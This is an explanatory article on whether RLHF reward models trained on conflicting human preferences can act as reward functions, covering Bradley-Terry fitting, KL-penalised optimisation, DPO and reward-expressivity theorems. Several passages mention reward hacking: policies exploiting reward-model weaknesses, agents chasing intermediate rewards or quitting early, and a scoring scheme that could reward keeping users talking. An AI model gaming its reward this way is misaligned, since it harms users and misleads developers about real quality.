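# Can reward models trained on conflicting human preferences be treated as reward functions?

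## What is a reward function, and what is a reward model?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, where reward is a numerical signal. In its classical form, someone writes a rule before training that assigns a reward to each situation and action. This rule is the reward function, and it defines the task.

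Nobody knows how to write such a rule for much of what people want from a language model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses instead. A second network, the reward model, learns to score responses so as to predict which one people will prefer, and the language model is then trained to produce responses that score well. But people disagree with one another about which response is better, and the same person's judgement varies from one occasion to the next. Whether a score fitted to such judgements can serve as a reward function depends on what a reward function guarantees in its original setting.

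### The classical setting

The formal frame is the Markov decision process (MDP). Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, define it by six ingredients:

- a set of states S and a set of actions A;
- a transition function P, which gives the probability of each next state after action a in state s;
- a distribution over starting states;
- a reward function R, which gives a number R(s, a) for taking action a in state s;
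- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and on nothing earlier. A run through the process is a trajectory, and its return is the discounted sum of the rewards along it:

R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + …

A policy is the rule by which the agent picks actions, possibly at random. The agent's objective is the expected return, and an optimal policy is one whose expected return no other policy exceeds. Two further quantities help in finding it. The value of a state is the return the agent can expect if it starts there and follows its policy. The Q-function gives the same forecast for a state and a particular first action, so anyone who had the Q-function of an optimal policy could act optimally by choosing, in each state, the action with the highest Q. (Value in this sense is a forecast of reward and has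 nothing to do with moral values.)

Chess is one example. A textbook chapter, *Reinforcement learning*, sets the reward at +1, −1 or 0. Suppose these stand for a win, a loss and a draw, every move before the end earns nothing, and γ is 1. The expected return is then the probability of winning minus the probability of losing. A tournament gives one point for a win and half a point for a draw, so the expected points per game are (1 + expected return) / 2, and the policy with the highest expected return also has the most expected points. Because the reward follows the rules of the game, there is no need to check after training whether a high return meant good chess.

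Even here the designer has choices to make, such as the discount factor γ. With γ at 0.9, a certain win twenty moves away is worth about 0.12, while an even chance of winning in ten moves, with a draw otherwise, is worth about 0.17. The agent will therefore gamble, which is optimal for the task as defined, but that task is not quite the same as winning at chess.

Outside board games, reward functions are more often defined wrongly. Kaufmann and colleagues collect cases in which agents chased intermediate rewards without reaching the goal, or quit a game early to avoid negative ones. They also ask what reward would suit a household robot or a car in a busy city, and it is hard to think of one. Maximal reward therefore guarantees success only when the designer has managed to specify success in the reward function, and RLHF is meant for tasks where designers have not managed this.

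### From comparisons to a score

RLHF usually starts from a language model trained on a large body of text and then fine-tuned on examples of good responses. Workers then judge which of two or more responses to a prompt is better, generally under detailed instructions about what to favour. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes several formats: ranking a whole batch, scoring responses from 1 to 5 and then ranking them, and choosing between two. Developers often reduce all of these to pairs of one chosen and one rejected response, discarding how much better the chosen one was.

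*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, uses an example from PRISM, a public dataset of human judgements on the output of many language models. The prompt is a question about who is president of South Africa. One response gives only the name Jacob Zuma. The other names Cyril Ramaphosa, as of the model's last update, and advises checking a recent source. The person preferred the second response, which was more up to date but also longer and more cautious. The preference label alone doesn't show which of these properties led to the choice.

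To build a reward model, developers typically take a pretrained language model and replace its output layer with a small one that produces a single number. They use the number produced at the end of the text, after the network has processed the whole prompt and response. According to *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), the standard method discards the outputs at every earlier point.

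What connects this number to the comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It supposes that each item has a hidden score r and that the chance of preferring A to B is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B),

where σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Equal scores give an even chance. A gap of 1 gives 73 percent and a gap of 3 gives 95 percent. Training looks for the scores under which the recorded choices are most probable, and that amounts to minimising, over all the pairs,

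loss = log(1 + exp(r_rejected − r_chosen)).

The loss is about 0.13 if the chosen response scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 2.13 if the chosen response scores 2 points lower. The 2023 paper by Lambert, Gilbert and Zick swaps the two scores in this formula, which must be a misprint, because minimising that version would train a network to score rejected responses higher. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the correct form and the equivalent −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected). *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) describes this loss as the default objective for reward modelling from pairs.

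Comparisons can't determine the scores themselves, because the formula uses only the difference between scores. Adding 5 to the score of every response to a prompt changes none of the predicted choices. This is harmless for training, since the best response also stays the same. A more serious problem is what the hidden score is supposed to represent. Kaufmann and colleagues explain the Bradley-Terry model as describing a judge who has a utility for each option and sometimes errs in reporting it. They add that researchers tacitly assume the fitted utility has the same optimal policy as a true reward function. A single utility reported with occasional errors is a reasonable description of one tired worker, but less obviously of several hundred workers who want different things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, recommends reading the model as a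 "local approximation to a complex feedback process", which seems about right.

In the last stage the language model becomes the agent. Its policy π is its distribution over responses y to a prompt x, and training looks for the policy that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the average score of the policy's responses, and the second is the KL penalty. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average over those responses of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), where π_ref is a reference model, typically the fine-tuned model from which training began. It is zero when the two distributions are the same. If β is 0.1 and the policy is ten times as likely as the reference model to produce a response, the penalty is 0.23 points each time the policy produces it. Developers often use an algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization to maximize the objective, although it has an exact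 solution that fits on one line.

This objective uses little of the MDP's structure. The prompt is the only state, the entire response is the only action, and the episode then ends, so there are no later rewards to discount. Such a problem is called a contextual bandit. The KL penalty is an addition that the chess example does not need, since a chess program that wins in an unfamiliar style has still won. Liu and colleagues explain that without the penalty, the policy may drift far from its starting point and exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead of improving. Developers therefore do not want to maximize the score alone, which is a departure from the classical view of reward.

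### The argument of Lambert, Gilbert and Zick

Lambert and colleagues trace this departure to the history of RLHF, whose optimisation methods come from control theory, the engineering discipline of steering physical systems. In control theory, a cost or reward is tied to a clear definition of success. Their example is the least energy that a system can use over an episode. They contrast this with reward models that "aggregate multimodal preferences".

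Preferences are multimodal, in the statistical sense used here, when their distribution over people or contexts has several peaks, or modes. Elsewhere in machine learning, "multimodal" usually describes systems that handle text, images and sound together. Suppose that half the users who ask for comments on a draft want them blunt and the other half want them gentle. The average preference is for moderately blunt comments, which may be what no user wants. Lambert and colleagues use the word in this statistical sense when they warn that averaging across groups can squash "multi-modal beliefs", especially those of underrepresented groups.

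Multimodality is a stronger condition than disagreement. If people differ about the ideal length of an answer but most of them cluster around two paragraphs, an answer of two paragraphs will suit nearly everyone tolerably well, and the average is a decent guide. With two separate peaks it can be a guide to nothing. The peaks may also lie within one person, who wants blunt comments on a grant application and gentle ones on a wedding speech. If the prompt does not mention the purpose, the purpose is hidden context: something that affects the judgement and that the reward model never receives. In all these cases the training data contain the same thing, a split vote. When the vote between two responses is even, the Bradley-Terry model fits equal scores to them, just as it would if every single person were indifferent. (With many responses in play the fitted scores come to resemble Borda scores,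 a response's chance of beating a random alternative before a random judge.)

Lambert and colleagues also object that human preferences drift, whereas a reward function in reinforcement learning is supposed to give the same reward for the same state and action every time. Someone who labels many examples in a row may end with a different standard from the one they started with, yet training treats the labels as independent. Lambert repeats the point in his textbook and adds that a preference model at best compresses a many-sided reward into a single number. The claim about drift seems right about people, but it does not apply to the trained reward model. Its weights are fixed, so it gives the same score to the same text every time, even though drift makes that score out of date.

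The paper also claims that most reward functions can return an explicit optimal behaviour and that models of human preferences cannot. Taken literally, this is too strong. If the length of a response is capped, there are finitely many possible responses, so at least one has the highest score. But unlike with a won game, someone can reasonably deny that a top-scoring response is the best answer, because the score is only an estimate of something else.

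Lambert and colleagues identify four assumptions and six presumptions of RLHF. The assumptions are explicit premises with a basis in some body of theory, while the presumptions are premises that practitioners adopt implicitly because the method depends on them. Seven of the ten relate to the contrast with control.

- People can quantify and measure any preference or goal (Assumption 2). The chess reward needs no measurement at all, because the rules supply it.
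- A higher raw reward corresponds to better behaviour (Assumption 3). This is the premise that chess satisfies by definition.
- Reward maximisation problems have optimal solutions (Assumption 4).
- Shifts in preference over time and between contexts do not spoil a reward function as a target (Presumption 2).
- Pairwise preferences are a suitable basis for human values (Presumption 3).
- One model can represent the preferences of many users, by aggregating and comparing their individual utilities (Presumption 4). Economists disagree about whether such aggregation is possible, and Lambert and colleagues consider RLHF practice looser than the economics.
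- The process extracts preferences uniformly across users (Presumption 6). A comparison about healthcare, for instance, may count for exactly as much as one about food.

Presumption 4 matters most. The others could all hold for a single person with stable preferences, and a reward model for that person would look much like a classical reward function. But moving from one person to many has no counterpart in the control problems these methods came from.

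The paper makes a historical and conceptual argument and reports no experiments. The most relevant figure it cites, from earlier work, is that reward models and humans agree on roughly 60 to 75 percent of comparisons. Conflicting preferences between people could explain the disagreement, but so could careless labelling or pairs of nearly equal quality. Only data on individual judges can show whether preferences have several peaks and how far apart those peaks are.

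### Three senses of validity

"Valid" can mean three things here. In chess they coincide, which is why the classical literature seldom had to tell them apart.

Formal validity concerns only whether the algorithm has a well-defined objective. It does if the reward model gives one finite number for every prompt and response, these numbers stay fixed while the policy trains, and some policy attains the maximum. These conditions don't involve humans, so a network that scored each response by counting its commas would meet them. The requirement that the numbers stay fixed excludes many RLHF designs outside language modelling, because their reward models keep learning while the agent trains. The agent then faces what Kaufmann and colleagues call a non-stationary environment.

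A reward model has representational validity if its scores rank responses in the order that the people it represents would. Developers usually test this by measuring how often the model agrees with human comparisons held out from training. Lambert and colleagues doubt that this measure reveals conflicts between people or contexts, and a simple example supports them. A model that sides with a 60 percent majority on every pair matches 60 percent of the labels, but so does a model that gets 40 percent of pairs wrong on questions where everyone agrees. A better test measures agreement separately for each group of judges and each kind of context. If groups rank the same responses in opposite orders, no single score can represent them all, and someone has to decide whose ranking it should follow.

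A reward model has practical validity if raising its score improves the outcome. To test this, one can train a series of policies under weaker and weaker KL penalties, so that the score rises, and have people judge the responses without seeing the scores. The reward model passes for as long as their judgements improve too. Lambert and colleagues observe that practitioners call a reward model good when it is good for the downstream task, which is a rough version of this test and does not address the representational question. A reward model could also pass the representational test and fail the practical one. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that the reward model learns from comparisons but is used to train an agent, and that this mismatch may lead to poor policies. For example, a reward model can correctly order every pair that the workers saw and still give a very high score to some strange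 response unlike any of them, which policy training may then find because it searches for high scores.

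## Can a reinforcement learning algorithm simply use a reward model as its reward?

A reinforcement learning algorithm can formally use a reward model as its reward if the developers freeze the model before they start training the policy. *CPGD* (2025), a paper on stable reinforcement learning for language models, defines the reward function as deterministic, and the frozen score fits that definition. Classical theory also allows a noisy score, as long as its average for each prompt and response stays fixed. Disagreement among the people who supplied the comparisons affected the scores the network learned, but it does not stop an algorithm from maximising them. Hidden context does not prevent this either, because the score depends only on the text.

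Lambert and colleagues claim that models of preference cannot return an explicit optimal behaviour, which is too strong if taken literally, as noted above. They may mean that nobody can compute the top-scoring response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) and a cap of 100 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses. But this doesn't disqualify a reward model as a reward function, because nobody has computed an optimal policy for chess either, and chess is the standard example of a task with a good reward function.

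*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes language generation as a decision process with the reward missing. Unlike chess, it has nothing that corresponds to winning, so developers have to construct the reward from data. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, hold that a reward model matters only in so far as maximising it produces a policy that people would endorse. An algorithm can therefore have a maximum to aim for, but showing that reaching it is a success requires evidence from outside the algorithm.

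### One action or many

Language models write one token at a time, which leaves two ways of describing the task as a Markov decision process.

| | Whole response as one action | Each token as an action |
|---|---|---|
| State | the prompt | the prompt and the tokens so far |
| Action | a complete response | the next token |
| Next state | none, the episode ends | the old state with the new token appended |
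| Reward | r(x, y) | 0 until the last token, then r(x, y) |
| Discount factor | irrelevant | usually 1 |

The left column is the contextual bandit from the previous section. The right column follows *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) and *Hista and Numca* (2026), a paper on estimating the value of half-finished responses.

With a discount factor of 1, a policy has the same expected return in both versions, because the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities and the only reward is the score at the end. Discounting would break this equivalence by shrinking the scores of longer responses more. At γ = 0.99, a score of 2 is worth about 0.74 at the start of a 100-token response and about 0.01 at the start of a 500-token one. The policy would therefore learn to write short responses if scores were positive and long ones if they were negative. Since comparisons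 don't determine the zero point of the scores, either effect would be an accident of training.

The Bellman equation, the central tool of classical theory, defines the value of a state as the expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The bandit version doesn't need this equation because there is no next state. In the token version, every reward but the last is zero, so the value of an unfinished response is the average value of its one-token continuations. These values are still useful for credit assignment, or working out which tokens raised or lowered the final score. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) typically trains a second network, sometimes as large as the policy itself, to estimate them.

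Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, argue that much current training makes no use of this structure. They examine Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which has no value network. GRPO samples a group of responses to one prompt, scores them, subtracts the group's mean from each score, divides by the standard deviation, and assigns the result equally to every token in the response. They consider rewards of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and ignore the KL penalty and the limits on step size. Under these conditions, GRPO closely resembles supervised training on the model's own responses, with positive weights on the correct ones and negative weights on the wrong ones. In their experiments on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on Countdown, a number puzzle, this supervised training performed about as well as GRPO.

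They conclude that what remains of reinforcement learning is sampling from the current policy and filtering by outcome. This seems fair for GRPO, although supervised learning does not ordinarily use negative weights, and their rewards came from an answer checker instead of a reward model. Their conclusion does not make RLHF formally invalid, because a contextual bandit has a well-defined objective.

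Exploration matters in both versions, because the policy learns only from the responses it samples. It is simpler than in the classical setting, where an agent may have to discover how its environment reacts. Here the next state is certain and the reward model can score any text, so exploring means searching a very large set. The next state is no longer certain when a model uses tools or converses over several turns. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) treats such agents as acting in a stochastic process, whose states include both the text they observe and the text they write. The Bellman equation then has to average over possible replies, and the choice of discount between turns starts to matter.

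### Why the best policy is a distribution

So far the KL penalty has been left aside. With it, the optimum has an exact formula. For a single prompt x, the objective is

J(π) = Σ_y π(y|x) [ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ].

Now define a distribution by reweighting the reference model:

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp( r(x, y)/β ).

Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the score gives

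r(x, y) = β log( π\*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).

When we substitute this into J, the reference model cancels and leaves

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π\*).

The term β log Z(x) does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so π\* is the only policy that attains the maximum. (Halpern and colleagues write the exponent as β times r, because their β is the reciprocal of the one used here.) The formula for π\* is explicit, although computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible response.

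Suppose there are three responses, A, B and C, with scores 0, 1 and 2, and the reference model produces them with probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent. With β at 1, the optimal policy produces them 28, 38 and 34 percent of the time, so B is the most frequent response even though C has the highest score. A policy that always answered C would get a score of 2 but incur a penalty of log 10, about 2.30, for a total of −0.30. The reference model's total is 0.50 and the optimal policy's is 0.77. With β at 0.1, the optimal policy produces C more than 99.9 percent of the time.

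Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) write in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty keeps the policy where the reward model is accurate and preserves some variety in its responses. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) state in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that a policy trained without the penalty puts all its probability on the single top-scoring response, a case of what they call preference collapse.

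Under this formula, the size of a score gap also matters. An extra point multiplies a response's odds relative to another's by exp(1/β), which is 2.7 when β is 1 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1. Two reward models that rank all responses identically can therefore lead to very different policies. Halpern and colleagues warn that errors that look minor in the reward model can grow this way during policy training.

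A classical MDP with finitely many states and actions always has a deterministic optimal policy. The KL-penalised problem differs because the penalty depends on the policy's own probabilities, whereas a classical reward depends only on the state and action. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) reconciles the two by adding β log π_ref to the score. Because π_ref stays fixed during training, the sum can serve as an ordinary reward. The rest of the penalty is an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for keeping its choices spread out. Reinforcement learning with such a bonus has a developed theory and its own Bellman equation, so the objective is still legitimate.

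### Removing the separate reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, uses the formula for the optimal policy in reverse. If every score function has an optimal policy, then a policy can stand for the score function under which it would be optimal. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two scores. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the term β log Z(x), which nobody can compute, drops out:

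P(A preferred to B) = σ( β log( π(A|x)/π_ref(A|x) ) − β log( π(B|x)/π_ref(B|x) ) ).

Training adjusts the language model until this formula makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. This doesn't require fitting a second network or sampling new responses. Each pair counts for more when the model currently ranks its two responses in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without this weighting. In their tests on controlling sentiment, summarising and single-turn dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO. Lambert recounts that DPO had little visible impact for some months, until developers found that it needed a lower learning rate.

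DPO doesn't avoid the problem of conflicting preferences, because it also assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, β log(π/π_ref) can express any score function that fits this model, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. The policy therefore contains an implicit reward. An evenly split vote between two responses pulls their implicit rewards together, as it would their scores in a separate reward model.

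Raheja and Pochhi identify two approximations in standard RLHF. It turns comparisons into individual scores, and it relies on the reward model to score responses that nobody compared. DPO avoids only the second, but it learns from a fixed set of pairs, so it depends more heavily on what those pairs contain. Raheja and Pochhi cite a theorem that such methods need data covering the responses of every possible policy, while reinforcement learning on fresh samples needs coverage only for the optimal policy.

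### Is the language model a Q-function?

The derivation of DPO treats the response as one action. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues repeat it for individual tokens. With an entropy bonus, the optimal policy satisfies

π\*(a|s) = exp( (Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s)) / β ),

where Q\* and V\* are the optimal Q-function and state value. A language model chooses its next token in the same way. It computes a number for each token in the vocabulary, called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating and normalising. We can therefore read the logits, scaled by β, as Q-values. Rafailov and colleagues conclude that a language model is always the optimal Q-function for some reward.

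This is less surprising than it sounds. It holds for any network with this kind of output, including one with random weights, and Rafailov and colleagues acknowledge that the corresponding reward may be badly behaved. The result becomes informative only when preference data have shaped the logits. For a model that DPO has trained to the optimum, the implicit reward of a token is

β log( π\*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ) = r(s, a) + V\*(s′) − V\*(s),

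where s′ is the state after the token. Until the last token r is zero, so the implicit reward measures how much the token changed the forecast. It is a form of advantage, the gain or loss from a particular action compared with the value of the state. Added up over a whole response, the intermediate forecasts cancel. What remains is the response's score minus V\* at the prompt, which is the same for every response to that prompt. The predicted preferences are therefore unchanged.

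Rafailov and colleagues looked for such credit assignment in a 2.8-billion-parameter model they had trained with DPO to summarise Reddit posts. In one post, someone had named a salary range of 38,000 to 45,000 in an interview and been offered 38,000. The researchers altered a correct summary of it to mention an offer of 250,000 and a management position. The implicit rewards changed mainly at these two errors, although the training data had contained only judgements of whole summaries. The researchers describe this evidence as qualitative and call for larger studies.

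They also tested the theory by search. If token probabilities encode a learned reward, searching for more probable responses should also find higher-scoring ones. Beam search does this by keeping several of the most probable partial responses at each step. On 256 prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge, keeping five improved the win rate by 10 to 15 percent over keeping one. With more than five, the summaries became very long and the win rate fell. Searching too hard for high values of the implicit reward apparently makes the responses worse, as it does with an explicit reward.

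### When the score reflects regret

Another reason a reward model might be an advantage function is that people may not judge by reward. The usual preference model assumes that people compare the total reward within each clip, known as the partial return. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) considers a task in which each step costs one point until the agent reaches a goal. Suppose one clip shows two steps straight towards the goal and another shows two steps directly away from it. Both have a partial return of −2, so the usual model predicts an even split, yet nearly everyone would prefer the clip that approaches the goal. Its regret is 0, while the other clip's is 4, because the agent has wasted two steps and needs two more to get back.

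Regret is the return lost through suboptimal actions, or the sum of the advantages with the sign reversed. If people prefer the clip with less regret, the standard loss function fits an approximation of the optimal advantage

A\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s).

Developers who then hand this function to a reinforcement learning algorithm have mistaken it for a reward.

With an exact advantage function, the mistake is harmless. The best action in each state has an advantage of 0, and every other action has a negative one. The highest possible total from any state is 0, and the agent reaches it only by choosing an optimal action every time. This holds for any discount factor. Learning can even be faster, because the reward at each step shows whether the action was good. Knox and colleagues found this speed-up across 100 small grid worlds, even with an approximate advantage function fitted to 100,000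 simulated preferences.

The approximation causes trouble. Adding a constant to every score leaves the predicted preferences between clips of equal length unchanged, so the best action in a state may score 0.3 or −0.3 instead of 0. If the agent can return to a state it has already visited and collect a positive total on the way, it will repeat that loop forever. If every such loop has a negative total, it will end the episode, even in a task where it should keep going.

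Knox and colleagues tested this explanation in 1,080 runs on 90 grid worlds, varying the number of preferences, the length of the clips and the noise in the judgements. They compared using the fitted function as a reward with choosing the action with the highest score. Performance differed in 75 runs, and in 73 of these the sign of the best loop correctly predicted which method would do better. When they shifted the scores so that the maximum in every state was 0, the difference disappeared in all 90 worlds. They do not recommend this shift in practice, because it could change the optimal policy if people had actually judged by partial return. They suggest including clips that continue past the end of an episode with zero reward, which moved the maxima closer to 0 but not all the way.

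The simulated judges in these experiments all followed the regret model, so the results show what happens if people judge by regret. In earlier work by the same group, *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), the regret model did better than the partial return model with real human preferences, which is evidence that people do judge this way. Still, judging by regret is demanding, because a judge must have some sense of how well things could go from each state.

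The issue hardly arises for single responses. Knox and colleagues note that the two preference models coincide when both sequences start in the same state, run to the end and involve no chance, as two complete answers to one prompt do. In conversations, however, standard RLHF scores each turn separately and ignores later ones. This amounts to a discount factor of 0 between turns, even though it is 1 between the tokens of a response. Knox and colleagues find this hard to justify if the score is a reward. If the score is an advantage, choosing the best-scoring response at every turn is correct, because the score already accounts for what comes later. But a developer who added up these scores over a conversation could run into the loop problem, because an accidental surplus of half a point per turn would reward the model for keeping the user talking.

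### When the reward model keeps changing

All of this assumes a frozen reward model. Developers may have good reason to retrain it, because the policy comes to produce responses unlike those that people compared, and new comparisons can correct the model's scores for such responses. Raheja and Pochhi describe an equivalent for DPO, an iterative version that alternates between collecting preferences on the current policy's responses and training on them. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026), a study of why language models call on external tools too often, gives the objective for round i as an average over pairs sampled from the policy of round i − 1.

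The objective is fixed within each round, so the results above apply there. But each policy helps determine the next round's objective, so the process as a whole need not maximise any single function. If the process converges, the final policy is optimal for scores fitted to its own responses.

When people's preferences conflict, the scores a reward model learns can depend on which responses are compared, so retraining can change the ranking even if nobody changes their mind. If everyone instead shared one set of scores and only reported them with noise, retraining would bring the model closer to those scores. Suppose that 60 percent of people prefer response A to B, 55 percent prefer A to C, and 90 percent prefer B to C. If all three pairs are compared equally often, B beats a random alternative 65 percent of the time and A only 57.5 percent. Halpern and colleagues show that a Bradley-Terry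 model with enough data and no limits on its scores ranks responses by this win rate, so it ranks B first. Training on these scores makes C rare. If the next round of comparisons contains only A and B, the new reward model ranks A first, because 60 percent of people prefer A to B.

A higher score in one round than in the last also doesn't show progress, because each new reward model has its own arbitrary zero point. To find out whether the latest policy is better than the previous one, developers have to score both with the same reward model or ask people to compare the two policies' responses.

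## What must be true of preferences before a reward function can represent them?

An algorithm can maximise a frozen score whatever people's preferences are like. Whether any score could represent those preferences is a separate question, and it is older than RLHF. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of a single numerical signal, an idea known as the reward hypothesis. If this were true without exception, any goal of any person or group could be written as a reward function, and the only difficulty would be finding it.

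*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) turned the hypothesis into a theorem with explicit conditions. It describes a goal as a set of preferences between lotteries. A lottery is a probability distribution over histories, and a history is a finite sequence of observations and actions. The paper uses lotteries because the environment and the agent may be unpredictable. A language model's policy is a lottery over responses, so preferring one policy to another means preferring one lottery to another.

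### Five axioms

Bowling and colleagues ask when a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step, can reproduce such preferences if the discount factor can also vary from step to step. A reward and discount of this kind exist if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms. The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern.

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent. Someone equally happy with an apple and a banana satisfies this, but someone who has no idea how the two compare does not.
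- Transitivity: a person who likes apples at least as much as bananas, and bananas at least as much as chocolate, likes apples at least as much as chocolate.
- Independence: a person who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to a toss of the same coin between a banana and chocolate.
- Continuity: if the banana ranks between the other two, some chance of an apple, with chocolate otherwise, is exactly as good as a banana for certain.
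- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step t in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by γ(t), a number from 0 to 1 that depends only on that step. A long walk before dinner may make someone care less about what is for dinner, but by the same proportion for every pair of dishes.

With the first four axioms alone, every history has a utility u, and the utility of a lottery is the average utility of its histories. Only the zero point and the unit of u are arbitrary. One could then define the reward for a step as the utility it adds to the history so far. But that reward depends on everything that happened earlier, so an agent would have to remember the whole history to compute it.

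The fifth axiom removes the dependence on the past. Write t·A for the history that begins with step t and continues with A. In terms of utilities, the axiom is

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) [ u(A) − u(B) ],

which rearranges to

u(t·A) − γ(t) u(A) = u(t·B) − γ(t) u(B).

The two sides are equal for any A and B, so this quantity depends only on t. Call it r(t). Then u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t) u(A), which is how a discounted return builds up one step at a time. (Bowling and colleagues state the axiom as indifference between two lotteries, so it does not presuppose utilities.)

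A sensible goal can break the fifth axiom. Suppose someone dislikes eating the same thing twice in a day. They prefer meat for dinner if they had fish for lunch, and fish if they had meat. A multiplier between 0 and 1 can shrink the preference between two dinners but can't reverse it, so no reward for dinner that ignores lunch can represent these preferences.

*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) derives a similar result from memorylessness, the axiom that what has already happened does not change how a person ranks the possible futures. Under this axiom, each step has a reward and a positive multiplier on everything that follows. A plain sum of rewards, with every multiplier equal to 1, requires a stronger axiom called additivity. Under additivity, an agent can optimise each part of a trajectory separately and ignore the parts already settled.

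### Two acceptable styles

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example of a task that no Markov reward can express. An agent passes through two states with the same two actions available in each, and the acceptable policies are the two that choose different actions in the two states. If we swap the action labels in the second state, the acceptable policies become the two that choose the same action in both, as in a writing task where either of two options is acceptable if used consistently.

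Suppose a model writes an email in two steps, a greeting and then a body, and can make each of them formal or casual. The user is happy with either style as long as it is consistent. The reward for the body does not depend on the greeting, so the total is

r₁(greeting) + γ r₂(body).

For both consistent emails to be optimal, each must reach the highest possible total reward, M. The two mixed emails, formal then casual and casual then formal, together use the same four rewards as the consistent emails, so their totals also add up to 2M. Neither can exceed M, so both equal M. The mixed emails are therefore optimal too, and no choice of rewards makes only the consistent emails optimal.

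Relaxing the requirement so that the consistent emails only have to score somewhat higher than the mixed ones doesn't help here. The consistent emails' scores would still have to add up to more than the mixed emails' scores, and the two sums are always equal. Abel and colleagues give another task that no reward function can represent, in which an agent on a grid should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. They also show that relaxing the requirement does help in some other tasks, such as one where three of the four combinations are acceptable.

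A single acceptable behaviour never causes this problem. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out that a reward of +1 for the prescribed action in each state, and −1 for any other, makes any fixed deterministic policy optimal. The problem appears when several behaviours are acceptable but combinations of them are not. To test how common it is, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many environments, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly all the environments, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. This suggests that preferences with several peaks may be harder to represent, although the environments were tiny and Abel and colleagues warn that the trends may not hold elsewhere.

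Scoring the whole response removes the obstacle, because a reward model that reads the entire email can give 1 to both consistent versions and 0 to both mixed ones. If the reference model writes all four equally often and β is 0.5, the optimal policy under the KL penalty writes each consistent email 44 percent of the time and each mixed one 6 percent. Scoring token by token works equally well if the reward for the last token can depend on the first. Bowling and colleagues mention the same remedy for the original example, which is to make the state record more of the past. The problem would return if developers scored each paragraph, or each turn of a conversation, without showing the scorer what came before.

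### Where one annotator may break the axioms

For single responses, the fifth axiom doesn't restrict what people may prefer, so only the other four matter. Completeness and transitivity are enough to rank a finite set of responses. RLHF also needs independence and continuity, because it averages scores over the responses a policy produces, and an average is meaningful only if the sizes of the gaps between scores are meaningful. Annotators compare individual responses, not lotteries over them, so their labels don't test independence or continuity.

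*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) singles out the completeness axiom and raises a classic challenge from ethics, that some values, such as happiness and justice, might be incomparable. The philosopher Ruth Chang, whose discussion of the challenge the paper cites, observes that a stick can't simply be greater than a billiard ball, only greater in some respect, such as length or mass. Instructions to annotators can specify the respect, for instance by asking them to favour accuracy over tone. Where the instructions don't specify one, annotators have to choose it themselves, and their choice becomes hidden context.

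Incomparability is easy to confuse with indifference. Suppose an annotator can't choose between a funny wedding speech and a moving one. If they were indifferent, cutting one weak joke from the funny speech would make them prefer it. But they may well still be unable to choose, which would suggest that they find the speeches incomparable. If the labelling task requires an answer, they will give one anyway. If such answers split evenly, the reward model gives the two speeches equal scores, and any improvement to one then puts it ahead.

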